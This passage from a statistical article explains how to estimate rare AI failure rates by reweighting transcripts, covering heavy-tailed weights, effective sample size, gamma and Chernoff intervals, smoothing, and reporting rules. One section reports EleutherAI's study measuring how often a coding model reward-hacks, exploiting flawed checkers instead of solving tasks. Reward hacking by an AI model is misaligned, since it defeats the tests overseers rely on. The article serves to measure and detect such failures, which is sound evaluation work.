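for large x, then α is the *tail index*. Smaller values mean heavier tails. *The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less*, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less.

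When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the weighted estimate still converges to the right answer, but slowly. The sum of squared weights grows as N^(2/α), faster than the sample size N, so the estimated variance per transcript does not converge. With α = 1.5, a sample 100 times as large has an effective count only about 22 times as large. Halving the typical error then takes about eight times as many transcripts, compared with four when the variance is finite.

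Weights based on shares of use can't behave like this, because they have a maximum. Ratios of response probabilities also have a maximum if responses have limited length and the source gives every possible token some minimum probability, but that maximum can be so large that no realistic sample would come near it.

To get the *Hill estimate* of α, one divides each of the k largest weights by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. The estimate describes only the part of the tail that the sample has reached, so a low value doesn't prove that the variance is infinite.

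### Why long responses are worse

A response's log weight is a sum of one term per token, so its variance s² grows with the response's length. It grows faster than proportionally if the terms tend to have the same sign, for example because one model prefers a more formal style throughout. If the log weight is normally distributed, the weight is *log-normal*, and the ratio of the effective count to the sample size tends to exp(−s²) as the sample grows.

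That limit is hard to reach. Weighting each transcript by w shifts the bell curve of log weights up by s standard deviations, so half of the total weight belongs to transcripts more than s standard deviations above the mean. Weighting by w² doubles the shift, so half of the total squared weight belongs to transcripts more than 2s standard deviations above the mean.

| s² | Effective fraction | Transcripts that carry half of the weight | Transcripts that carry half of the squared weight |
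| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 1 in 740 | 1 in a billion |

At s² = 9, which the earlier illustration reached with 900 tokens, a sample of 100,000 transcripts would include about 135 of those that carry half of the weight, but almost certainly none of those that carry half of the squared weight. The estimated rate might be tolerable, but its error bar would be much too short. The formula gives an effective number of 12, while a typical sample would give one in the low hundreds, according to a rough calculation that omits weights too rare to appear.

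Log-normal weights have finite variance for every value of s². But at s² = 9, the Hill estimate of the tail index from the top 1% to 5% of the weights would be between 0.8 and 1, wrongly suggesting an infinite mean.

### How many transcripts are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive the necessary sample size without using the variance. Their answer depends on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average of the log weight over the target distribution. If this is L, the required number of samples is roughly

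exp(L)

More precisely, exp(L + t) samples are enough and exp(L − t) are too few, where t must exceed the typical variation of the log weight under the target. With too few samples, there is a substantial chance that the estimate is far off. A huge variance doesn't establish that chance, because extremely rare samples can inflate the variance of an estimate that is usually accurate.

For log-normal weights, L is s²/2 and the typical variation is s. At s² = 36, the threshold exp(L) is about 66 million samples, give or take a factor of 400, while the variance formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. At s² = 9, the threshold is about 90, give or take a factor of 20, so the result is of little use for samples of moderate size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that exp(L) is still the relevant size when the variance is infinite, as long as L is finite.

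The theorem needs a different L for rare failures, because an error of one percentage point, though small for a rate of 50%, makes an estimate of a 0.1% rate useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version for the ratio of the estimate to the truth, in which L is the average of ln(w/R) over the target's failures only, where R is the true failure rate. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the general version gives a threshold of 1.4 transcripts, far too few to estimate a failure rate, while the version for failures gives about 4,400.

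Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this threshold with an exact condition. It uses the weight of a failure drawn at random from the target, divided by the failure rate. As the problem gets harder, the ratio of the weighted estimate to the true rate stays close to 1 if and only if the sample size becomes large compared with this number. In the example, 98% of the target's failures come from the rare use, and for them the number is 100/0.0205, or about 4,900, so a sample of 1,000 is well short. With 15,000 transcripts, the chance of seeing no failure from the rare use falls to 5%, and with 50,000 the relative standard error is about 31%.

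Beh and colleagues also show that reweighting can fail where sampling directly from the target would succeed, if the source produces failures much less often than the target. In the example, the source fails 0.07% of the time and the target 2.05%. Matching the precision of 1,000 new transcripts from the target would require about 100,000 reweighted ones.

An evaluator can't use these results to check whether a given sample is large enough, because L and R depend on the target distribution, and the evaluator is reweighting because the target's failures are unknown. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common substitute, stopping when the estimated variance is small, is flawed. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every source and target, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. Their bound on that size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance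 of 0.1, so the reasoning in the proof is more useful than the bound itself.

Their more practical example reweights sequences of 100 fair coin flips to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the weight by 1.4 and each tail by 0.6, much as each token multiplies the weight of a response. The average weight should be 1. In a run of up to a million sequences, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the actual error was not.

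Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the 1-in-1,000 example the average is about 6%, so the test would correctly reject 1,000 transcripts as too few. But an evaluator with one fixed sample can't compute the average, and in the 37% of samples without a rare transcript, the largest share is 0.1%, far below the threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample in which half of the target's probability is on a single point that the source seldom draws, and even the average over repeated samples gives the wrong answer. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that measures based on weights alone ignore where the samples lie.

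### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) expected that making the weights more even would let them evaluate new models from old responses. They collected responses from five *policies* (combinations of model and instructions) to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor answers.

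GPT-5 graded every response for quality, and these grades served as the truth. The methods under test used GPT-5's grades for some of the responses to correct a cheaper model's scores for all of them. One group of methods estimated each policy's average quality by reweighting the base policy's responses. Another group scored fresh responses from each policy, which requires no weights.

With raw weights, the effective number was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the sample for the three policies that differed from the base. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights so that they depended only on the cheap score, keeping their average at 1, and the effective number rose to between 82% and 95%. Yet the smoothed estimates put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, while estimates from fresh responses put 94% in the right order.

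This is probably because the smoothed weights vary so little. For the policy with the modified prompt, an effective number of 95% means that the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around an average of 1, so the weighted average can't move far from the plain average of the base policy's responses. Smoothing made the estimates for different policies more alike without adding information about how the policies differ.

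Excluding the deliberately poor policy, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 99% of the time with smoothed weights and 98% with raw ones. They were too wide to rank the policies, whereas those in the 1-in-1,000 example were too short. One likely reason for the difference is that the study estimates average quality, to which every response contributes, while a sample can miss most of the information about a rare failure.

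### A lower limit on the error

Landesberg and Narayan explain the result with a lower bound on the standard error. Pick a region of responses that matters under the target. Let α now be its probability under the target, β its probability under the source, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for a given response in the region. Then

standard error ≥ σ × (α/√(βn)) × √(1 + χ²)

To see where the bound comes from, suppose all the weights in the region are equal. The sample has about βn responses there, each with weight α/β. The noise in their sum is σ(α/β)√(βn), and dividing by n gives σα/√(βn). If the weights vary within the region, the last factor raises the bound. In that factor, 1 + χ² is the region's average squared weight divided by the square of its average weight.

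For a transcript with a fixed verdict, the outcome given the response doesn't vary, so the outcome noise σ is zero and the bound is uninformative. The derivation of the bound still works if σ instead measures how much verdicts vary within a stratum of constant weight. For the rare use in the 1-in-1,000 example, α is 0.1, β is 0.001 and σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The bound for 1,000 transcripts is then 4 percentage points, close to the true standard error of 4.5. An evaluator who knows the shares and guesses the failure rate can calculate this bound without having seen any rare transcripts.

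To measure overlap, Landesberg and Narayan define the region as responses that are about as predictable under the target policy as its own, with the limit set so that 90% of its own responses qualify. The region contained 80% of the base policy's responses for the copy with a different seed, 49% for the modified prompt, 26% for the poor policy and 19% for the larger model. They recommend against reweighting when this share is below 70%.

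Poor overlap in this sense can't fully explain the inflation. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.19, the ratio α/√β is only about 2, but the study's reported standard errors were inflated 24 to 61 times. The modified prompt had the largest inflation despite having the best overlap of the three. By the formula, most of the inflation must come from uneven weights within the region.

Some of that unevenness was probably spurious. The copy with a different seed had the same response probabilities as the base policy, so all its weights should have been 1. Its raw effective number was 26% instead of 100% because the hosting service's token probabilities were unreliable. Its estimated tail index was 1.08, and those of the other three policies were between 0.13 and 0.56. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, but true weights average 1 over the source, so the low estimates must reflect either a sample that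 doesn't reach far enough into the tail or incorrect probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate the effects of unreliable probabilities and poor overlap.

The bound holds for an unbiased estimate, but its proof uses the exact weights, so it doesn't support their further claim that smoothing can't overcome it. Smoothing can reduce the standard error in exchange for some bias, and the typical error did fall from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, again leaving out the poor policy. This is an improvement for rough estimates of quality, but it didn't help with the ranking.

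Landesberg and Narayan isolated the effect of length in a simulation with exact weights, using sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For medium and large differences between source and target, the share of source sequences in the target's region fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The typical error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error with fresh sequences stayed near 0.01 at every length.

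### Ten decisions can be enough

Weights can degenerate after far fewer steps than a long response has tokens, as a study of medical records shows. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested treatment policies on the records of 500 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Each recorded treatment has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its estimated probability under the clinicians' practice. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

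Although the average stay had fewer than ten decisions, the effective number of patients out of 500 was 2.1 for a language model without special training and 1.9 for the method Pei and colleagues propose. They had already limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 89% of the ratios for the model without special training. A small network trained to imitate the clinicians had an effective number of only 2.5, because slight differences at each decision compound over a stay. Pei and colleagues cite an earlier sepsis study with 3.3 effective admissions out of 2,531.

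Their main estimate combines a fitted model of outcomes with a weighted correction for that model's errors. It puts the proposed method 0.214 above the clinicians on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The interval comes from resampling the same patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. Resampling can't add heavily weighted patients that the records lack, and with about two effective patients, the correction gives little protection if the outcome model is wrong. The low effective count is a useful warning here, but *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that a high count doesn't imply that the method is working.

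### Rare exploits during training

EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared weighted estimates of a model's rate of *reward hacking* with directly measured rates as the model changed during training. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the test of its work instead of solving the task. The group trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems with exploitable checkers, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

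To find exploits while they were still rare, the group trained a second copy of the model to produce them, then started the original model's reasoning with the opening words of the second copy's reasoning. They weighted each response by the probability of those opening words under the original model divided by their probability under the second copy. The measured rates came from repeated attempts without those opening words, 64 per problem at the early checkpoints and 3 at the later ones.

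| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoints 1 and 15, the estimates were about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is based on about two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the error. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell at least a hundredfold while the measured rate rose by half. Some later estimates are above 100%, which is impossible for a rate but can happen when averaging weighted failures because the weights have no upper limit.

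EleutherAI notes that the estimate is unbiased in theory but almost always too low in practice, because the weights have a very heavy tail. The early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. The trend in these estimates was more informative than their level. It distinguished the six kinds of exploit that later became common from ten cases in which exploits did not, although this mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other things.

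The group also identified which exploits the weighted sample had missed. At checkpoint 15, a word search found no terms such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of the reasoning that led to measured exploits. Early exploits mostly came from innocent reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, whereas the second copy's openings steered towards an exploit from the start. As in the test by Reichherzer and colleagues, the source failed often, but mostly in ways that were unusual for the target.

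## Intervals, checks and new samples for uneven weights

The intervals that were too short in the 1-in-1,000 example used only the weights of failures in the sample. An unseen failure could have had a weight of 100, and an evaluator who knows the shares of use knows that weight before grading any transcripts. One way to fix the intervals is to include that weight in the calculation.

### The gamma interval

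Epidemiologists have the same problem with age-adjusted disease rates. They count cases in each age group and weight the groups to match a standard population, so a group that is scarce in the study but common in the standard population gets a large weight. *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) constructs an interval for this kind of weighted sum, treating the counts as Poisson.

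They start from an exact identity. If a Poisson count has mean μ, the chance of seeing x or more events equals the chance that a gamma variable with mean x and variance x falls below μ. The exact 95% limits for an ordinary count are therefore the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean and variance x, and the 97.5th percentile of one with mean and variance x + 1. The upper limit uses x + 1 because that is the next possible count.

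For weighted failures, let y be the sum of the weights, v the sum of their squares, and w_max the largest weight that any failure could have, whether or not the sample contains one. Then

lower limit = 2.5% point of the gamma distribution with mean y and variance v

upper limit = 97.5% point of the gamma distribution with mean y + w_max and variance v + w_max²

With unequal weights, the next possible total depends on which kind of failure comes next, and Fay and Feuer assume it is the kind with the largest weight. If all the weights are equal, the interval is exact.

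In the coding-and-chat example, y is 17, v is 17.8 and w_max is 1.8. Dividing the limits by the 10,000 transcripts gives 0.098% and 0.288%, compared with 0.087% and 0.253% from the normal formula. The difference is much larger in the 1-in-1,000 example. If the sample contains no failures, the upper limit is 369/1,000, or about 37%. The interval contains the true rate of 2.05% in about 98% of samples, whereas the earlier intervals contained it in about one in six.

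The known shares lower this limit, as they do for the Barlow-Beeston interval. The rare use can contribute at most 10 percentage points. Ordinary use had no failures in the sample and can contribute at most 0.33 points, so the limit falls to about 10.3%.

Fay and Feuer tested the gamma interval in 500 simulated settings, each with 18 age groups and an average of ten cases. As the weights became more uneven, the upper limits of two competing methods fell below the true rate too often, while the gamma limit became more conservative. The gamma intervals were only about 10% longer on average.

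Their most instructive example uses real data on Down syndrome among fifth and later children born in Michigan from 1950 to 1964, with rates adjusted for the mother's age. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 births to mothers under 20, where a single case would have had a weight of 34.6. For mothers of 25 and over, the weights were between 0.06 and 0.23. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000. The upper limit was about 84 with the competing methods and 188 with the gamma method. Fay and Feuer then simulated data in which the youngest mothers had the same rate as those in the whole state. The upper limit of a 95% interval should be too low in at most 2.5% of trials. The competing limits were too low in 16% and 20% of trials, and the gamma limit in none.

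Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compared Fay and Feuer's interval with three narrower variants on simulated and county-level death rates. One variant replaces the largest weight with the effective weight, Σw²/Σw. Apart from rounding, its upper limit comes from the same gamma distribution that Argüelles and colleagues use for the expected count in a histogram bin, so its coverage is evidence about the physicists' method. Among Hispanic residents, 443 counties had 10 to 19 deaths from all causes and age weights whose standard deviation was more than half their mean. The variant reached its nominal coverage in 345 of these counties, and Fay and Feuer's interval did so in all 443. In the coding-and-chat example, the standard deviation of the two strata's weights is 0.8 times their mean, so the physicists' method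 would be risky there too.

Fay and Feuer's interval is often wider than necessary. *Matched Filters for Source Detection in the Poissonian Noise Regime*, on finding faint astronomical sources, compares the underlying approximation with a million simulated sums and suggests shifting the curve down by about half of one effective weight. For a safety rate, an upper limit that is somewhat too high is better than one that is too low. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) adapts Fay and Feuer's method from death rates to weighted surveys of rare conditions, where the normal interval has poor coverage.

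### A bound that assumes only a largest weight

Nobody has proved that the gamma interval is always wide enough, although simulations so far support it. A cruder bound requires only independent transcripts and a known largest weight. Divide each transcript's weighted outcome by w_max, so that it becomes a number Z between 0 and 1. The exponential function curves upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints:

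e^(λZ) ≤ 1 − Z + Z e^λ

Averaging both sides shows that, among all such variables with mean μ, a yes-or-no outcome has the largest average exponential. The standard Chernoff argument, which turns that average into a limit on tail probabilities, then applies to any distribution of weights. If x is the estimated rate divided by w_max, the 95% interval for μ contains every value that satisfies

x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − μ)] ≤ ln(40)/N

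Multiplying its ends by w_max gives the interval for the rate. In the coding-and-chat example, the interval for the rate runs from 0.060% to 0.367% and is 1.6 times as wide as the gamma interval. With no failures in the 1-in-1,000 example, the upper limit is 36.8%, almost the same as the gamma limit.

For two strata, one can also calculate an interval from the exact binomial distributions. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) shows that the shortest such interval is one-sided if the estimate is no larger than the contribution of a single failure in the heavier stratum. In that case, it makes sense to report only an upper limit.

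### What the checks can and cannot detect

Both intervals need w_max. Ratios of response probabilities usually have no maximum small enough to be useful, so the evaluator has to judge the tail from the sample. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the largest weights. Under this distribution, the chance that a weight above the threshold exceeds it by more than x is

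(1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail. For heavy tails, k is the reciprocal of the tail index, so larger values are worse. The fit uses the largest fifth of the weights or the largest 3√N, whichever is fewer, which is 300 out of 10,000. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same rule and explains why k is informative: the average of wᵐ is finite only if k is below 1/m. A finite variance therefore requires k below 1/2.

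Vehtari and colleagues found that estimates were very stable when k was below about 1/3, and that the error of the raw weights grew considerably as k approached 1/2. Between 0.5 and 0.7, smoothed weights still gave usable results. Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical and the error estimates were unreliable. At 1 or above, even the mean is infinite.

Another weakness of k is that, when failures are rare, it mostly describes harmless transcripts. Vehtari and colleagues recommend also computing a k specific to the quantity of interest. If that quantity can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + y²), which is 1.41 for a failing transcript and 1 for a harmless one. With 45 failures among 10,000 transcripts, this hardly changes k. Fitting k to the failures alone doesn't help either, because the fit would use only a fifth of the 45 weights, or nine. The method stabilises small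 samples by adding the equivalent of ten observations at k = 0.5, so that assumption would contribute more than half of the estimate.

Two simpler checks are the effective number of failures and the change in the rate after dropping the heaviest failure. Both use only failures in the sample. Adding one failure of the largest possible weight and recalculating the rate reveals more. This table compares the checks on the coding-and-chat sample, the Michigan data, and the version of the 1-in-1,000 example with 20 ordinary failures and no rare ones.

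| | Coding and chat | Michigan births | 1-in-1,000 example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of failures | 16 | about 335 | 20 |
| Change if one drops the heaviest failure | −11% | −1% | −5% |
| Change if one adds a failure of the largest weight | +11% | +46% | about +550% |
| Gamma upper limit divided by the estimate | 1.7 | 2.5 | 21 |

The Michigan data look the most reliable on the first two checks because the group that could overturn the result contributed no cases. The problem shows up in the last two checks, but only because someone listed that group and knew its weight.

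Another quick check is to compare the average weight with 1, its expected value under the source distribution. In the 1-in-1,000 example, a sample without rare transcripts has an average weight of 0.90, and the shortfall of 0.10 is the rare use's share of the target. But the average can be close to 1 even when failures are missing from the sample. For example, an unseen kind of response that makes up 0.01% of the target and always fails could account for half of a 0.02% failure rate, but leaving it out lowers the expected average by only 0.0001.

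### Changing the weights

The remedies in this group accept some bias in exchange for less random variation. *Truncation* replaces every weight above a cap C with C. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule that sets the cap at √N times the average weight, which keeps the variance finite and makes the bias shrink to zero as the sample grows.

In the 1-in-1,000 example, the cap would be about 32, so a rare failure would count as 32 instead of 100, and the estimate would average 0.7% instead of 2.05%. Truncation would reduce the typical error from 4.5 to 2.0 percentage points. That is almost no better than ignoring the data and always reporting a rate of zero, which would give a typical error of 2.05 points.

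An interval around a truncated estimate must allow for the missing weight. The bias is the source average of (w − C)·y over transcripts with weights above C. Because y is at most 1, the bias can't exceed the average of (w − C) over the same transcripts. In the example, this limit is 0.001 × (100 − 32), or 6.8 points, which must be added to the upper end of the interval. When the weights are computed from response probabilities, the bias also can't exceed the target model's probability of producing a response with a weight above C. The evaluator can estimate that probability by sampling from the target model without grading the responses. If none of 10,000 sampled responses exceeds the cap, the allowance is still about 0.037 percentage points, which is tolerable for a rate of 0.17% but far too large for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

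*Pareto smoothing* keeps the large weights distinct instead of setting them all to one value. It sorts the largest weights, replaces each with the value expected for its rank under the fitted distribution, and caps the results at the largest raw weight. Vehtari and colleagues report a lower mean squared error than with either raw or truncated weights. The method can't restore a missing failure because it only revises weights already in the sample. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022), which applies the method to models built from differential equations, likewise states that no modification of the weights can correct for a source that is too far from the target.

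The *log-sum-exponential estimator* changes the average itself. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, take the weighted outcomes zᵢ = wᵢyᵢ and calculate

(1/λ) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(λzᵢ)]

with λ below zero. Very large outcomes make the exponential almost zero, so they can't dominate the sum. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns back into the ordinary average. In a test with ten draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 1, λ = −0.1 reduced the mean squared error from 1.54 to 0.13. The estimates were about 16% too low on average, and with λ fixed, a larger sample does not remove that bias.

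The bias is worse for rare failures. When nearly all outcomes are zero, the logarithm is close to linear, and the formula puts a soft cap of 1/|λ| on how much each failure counts. With λ = −0.1, a rare failure in the 1-in-1,000 example counts as 10 instead of 100, and the estimate settles at 0.24%, less than an eighth of the true rate. Behnamnia and colleagues designed the estimator for logged decisions with noisy rewards, where extreme values are often errors, but in a safety evaluation an extreme value may be the only evidence of the problem.

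### Capping the weights before sampling

An evaluator who generates new responses can limit the weights without introducing bias. Suppose each whole response comes from the target model with probability a, and otherwise from an altered model that fails more often. If Q(x) is the altered model's probability of response x, the source probability is

S(x) = a·T(x) + (1 − a)·Q(x)

The second term can't be negative, so S(x) is at least a·T(x). Dividing T(x) by S(x) gives

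w(x) ≤ 1/a

Mixing the models at every token gives a much weaker guarantee. Each token's source probability is then at least a times its target probability, so each token's ratio is at most 1/a. The weight is the product of these ratios, and for a response of m tokens the bound is

w(x) ≤ (1/a)^m

With a = 0.5, mixing whole responses caps the weight at 2, while mixing token by token caps it at about a million for a 20-token response. Few responses will come near the second cap, but an interval based on the largest possible weight has to use it.

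The cap on whole-response weights also limits the variance. The source average of w²y equals the target average of wy, which can't exceed R/a, where R is the failure rate. For rare failures, N mixed responses therefore give at least about as much precision as aN direct ones, however badly the altered model represents the target's failures. The cap limits the loss of precision but doesn't guarantee a gain over direct sampling. If 10,000 mixed responses with a = 0.5 contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.074%, twice the limit from 10,000 direct responses with no failures.

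Angell and colleagues mix token by token, which keeps every weight finite but not necessarily small. Switching to the target model after a few tokens limits the weights further, because the bound then grows only with the number of tokens before the switch. With a = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 32. Kim and colleagues apply the whole-item version to prompts, mixing in the ordinary distribution with a share of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which caps the weights at 10, 3.3 or 2.

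### Grading more of the heavy stratum

If the evaluator knows which kind of use has the large weight, the most effective remedy is also the simplest. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the rare use fails 20% of the time and makes up 10% of the target, so it contributes 2 percentage points to the rate. With 500 fresh transcripts of that kind, the standard error of the contribution is

0.1 × √(0.2 × 0.8/500) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points

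Combining this with the original sample's estimate for ordinary use gives a standard error of 0.19 points. Reaching the same precision by enlarging the original sample would take more than half a million graded transcripts. The evaluator may still have to search about 500,000 conversations to find 500 of the rare kind, but recognising a kind of use usually takes much less work than generating and grading a reply.

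For a given total number of transcripts, the best number to draw from each stratum is proportional to its target share times √(r(1 − r)), where r is its failure rate. Here that means about two rare transcripts for every ordinary one. The failure rates are unknown at the start, so a small pilot sample is needed to estimate them.

### Learning where a model fails

Often nobody knows in advance which inputs cause failures, so Kim and colleagues have a program learn this from the failures. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. They counted a failure when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. Failures clustered strongly. For one model and template, 82% of them occurred when a fraction in the problem was 2/7.

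Their *cross-entropy method* starts by sampling all values equally. After each of ten rounds, it shifts the sampling probabilities towards the values that appeared in failing problems. It weights each failure so that the new probabilities reflect how often each value would appear in failures under equal sampling. The final estimate uses the sampled failures, reweighted to equal sampling.

The method's largest saving was 156-fold, for one model on one template. In most settings the saving was between 2-fold and 17-fold, and where failures were spread out there was almost none. The title refers to "five-nines" reliability, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the rates measured to within about 1% were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. For combinations with no failures in a million draws, Kim and colleagues report only the exact upper limit, 0.00053%.

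Kim and colleagues tested coverage, which is unusual. They drew 100 samples for each setting and kept the results only if the 99% interval contained the true rate in at least 98 of them. This check is fairly lenient, since intervals with a true coverage of 96% would pass about a quarter of the time. It also requires the true rate. They approximated that with a billion draws from stored answers, but an evaluator measuring a new model has no such reference.

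### Splitting promising responses

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, the original model generates many responses in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished responses by their estimated chance of ending in failure, based on the model's internal activity. It then copies some responses and drops others until every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

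Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. The program replaces those two with 50 copies that each have a weight of 0.0004, and the other 98 with 50 responses that each have a weight of 0.0196. The total weight of each group stays the same (0.02 and 0.98), so the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it less precise.

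Uneven weights are still a problem because a failure that starts from an unpromising beginning has 49 times the weight of one that starts from a promising beginning. The failures that the internal signal misses therefore dominate the error. The copies also aren't independent because they share their opening words, so it is safer to repeat the whole procedure several times and use the spread between runs as the error bar. The method was reportedly more efficient than direct sampling in experiments on several safety tasks.

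### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, does not use reweighting for its main estimate. It applies to a model fine-tuned to fail less. For each token, ALE subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-probability from the base model's, then adds α times the difference to the base model's log-probability. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Positive values reverse the fine-tuning and make failures common.

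The next step is to choose an α. Above some value of α, nearly every output fails and the failure rate stops rising. Below that value, the logarithm of the rate often rises almost linearly with α. Reichherzer and colleagues find this linear range without grading, by measuring how far the outputs' distribution has moved from the base model's. They then grade 1,024 outputs at a single α near the top of the range.

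Those outputs supply both a failure rate and a slope. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of ln P is the average, over failing responses, of the slope of each one's log-probability. The models' token probabilities give this directly. If α* is the chosen point and s the estimated slope, the rate at any other point β is

P(β) = P(α*) · exp[(β − α*)s]

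In their introductory example, α* is 4.5, so the fine-tuned model lies 5.5 steps away. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of three over that distance.

Across 41 test cases, 37 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. For short expressions, which fail in only one way, extrapolating from and reweighting the same outputs were about equally accurate, with typical errors of a factor of 1.36 and 1.35 respectively. Reweighting a sample from a point chosen with graded pilot outputs lowered the typical error to a factor of 1.19 but needed about four times as many grades. The methods differed much more on complete functions, which can fail in several ways. The table gives six of the 12 complete-function cases, ordered by how many of the target's failures had an identical program in the amplified sample.

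| Target's failures also found in the amplified sample | Directly counted rate | Extrapolated ÷ counted | Reweighted ÷ counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The direct counts are uncertain, and the second row's count is based on only five failures. Still, reweighting clearly went wrong when the amplified sample lacked the target's kinds of failure, and it was the better method when the sample contained them. An evaluator can't see the first column, because it depends on a direct count of the failures.

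The reweighted rate is most useful as a cross-check on the extrapolated rate when the two disagree, because a large gap is a good reason to distrust both. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the estimates in the third row differ by only a factor of three and both are far too low. ALE also gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. The tests cover one 8-billion-parameter model, with fixed prompts and short programs, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight for long conversations.

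### What to publish, and when to publish no rate

Health statisticians have had to decide when a rate is too uncertain to print. In 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) had a rule to suppress or flag rates based on fewer than 20 events, as Talih and colleagues describe. Its later standard (NCHS, 2023) combines a minimum sample size with a limit on the relative width of the interval. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain how this standard applies to death rates from the 2023 data onwards in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*.

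A minimum number of failures isn't enough for reweighted rates, as the 740 Michigan cases show. A better rule would be to publish a rate only if the gamma interval's upper limit is at most twice the estimate. With equal weights, this requires at least eight failures. The coding-and-chat sample meets the rule, with a ratio of 1.7, but the Michigan data don't, with a ratio of 2.5. The factor of two is a judgement, and an evaluator might want a smaller factor for severe failures.

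Beside the rate, the evaluator should publish:

- the interval, the method behind it and the largest possible weight
- the number of failing transcripts, their effective number, and the rate with one more failure of the largest weight
- the source share, target share, transcripts and failures of each stratum, so that readers can apply their own mix of uses
- the origin of the weights, and any cap or smoothing together with its allowance for bias
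- for weights from response probabilities, the average weight and Pareto k
- the grader's error rates and any correction for related prompts

If the upper limit is more than twice the estimate, the evaluator should publish only the upper limit. If the weights have no useful maximum and k is above 0.7, or if the average weight clearly differs from 1, even an upper limit has no sound basis, and the evaluator should draw new samples before publishing one.

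For the coding-and-chat sample, the report would give a rate of 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0.10% to 0.29%. It would also include that the 45 failures are equivalent to 16 equally weighted ones, and that one more chat failure would raise the rate to 0.19%. For a sample without failures in the 1-in-1,000 example, it would give an upper limit of 10.3% instead of a rate, with a note that nearly all of this limit comes from a kind of use with one transcript or none.
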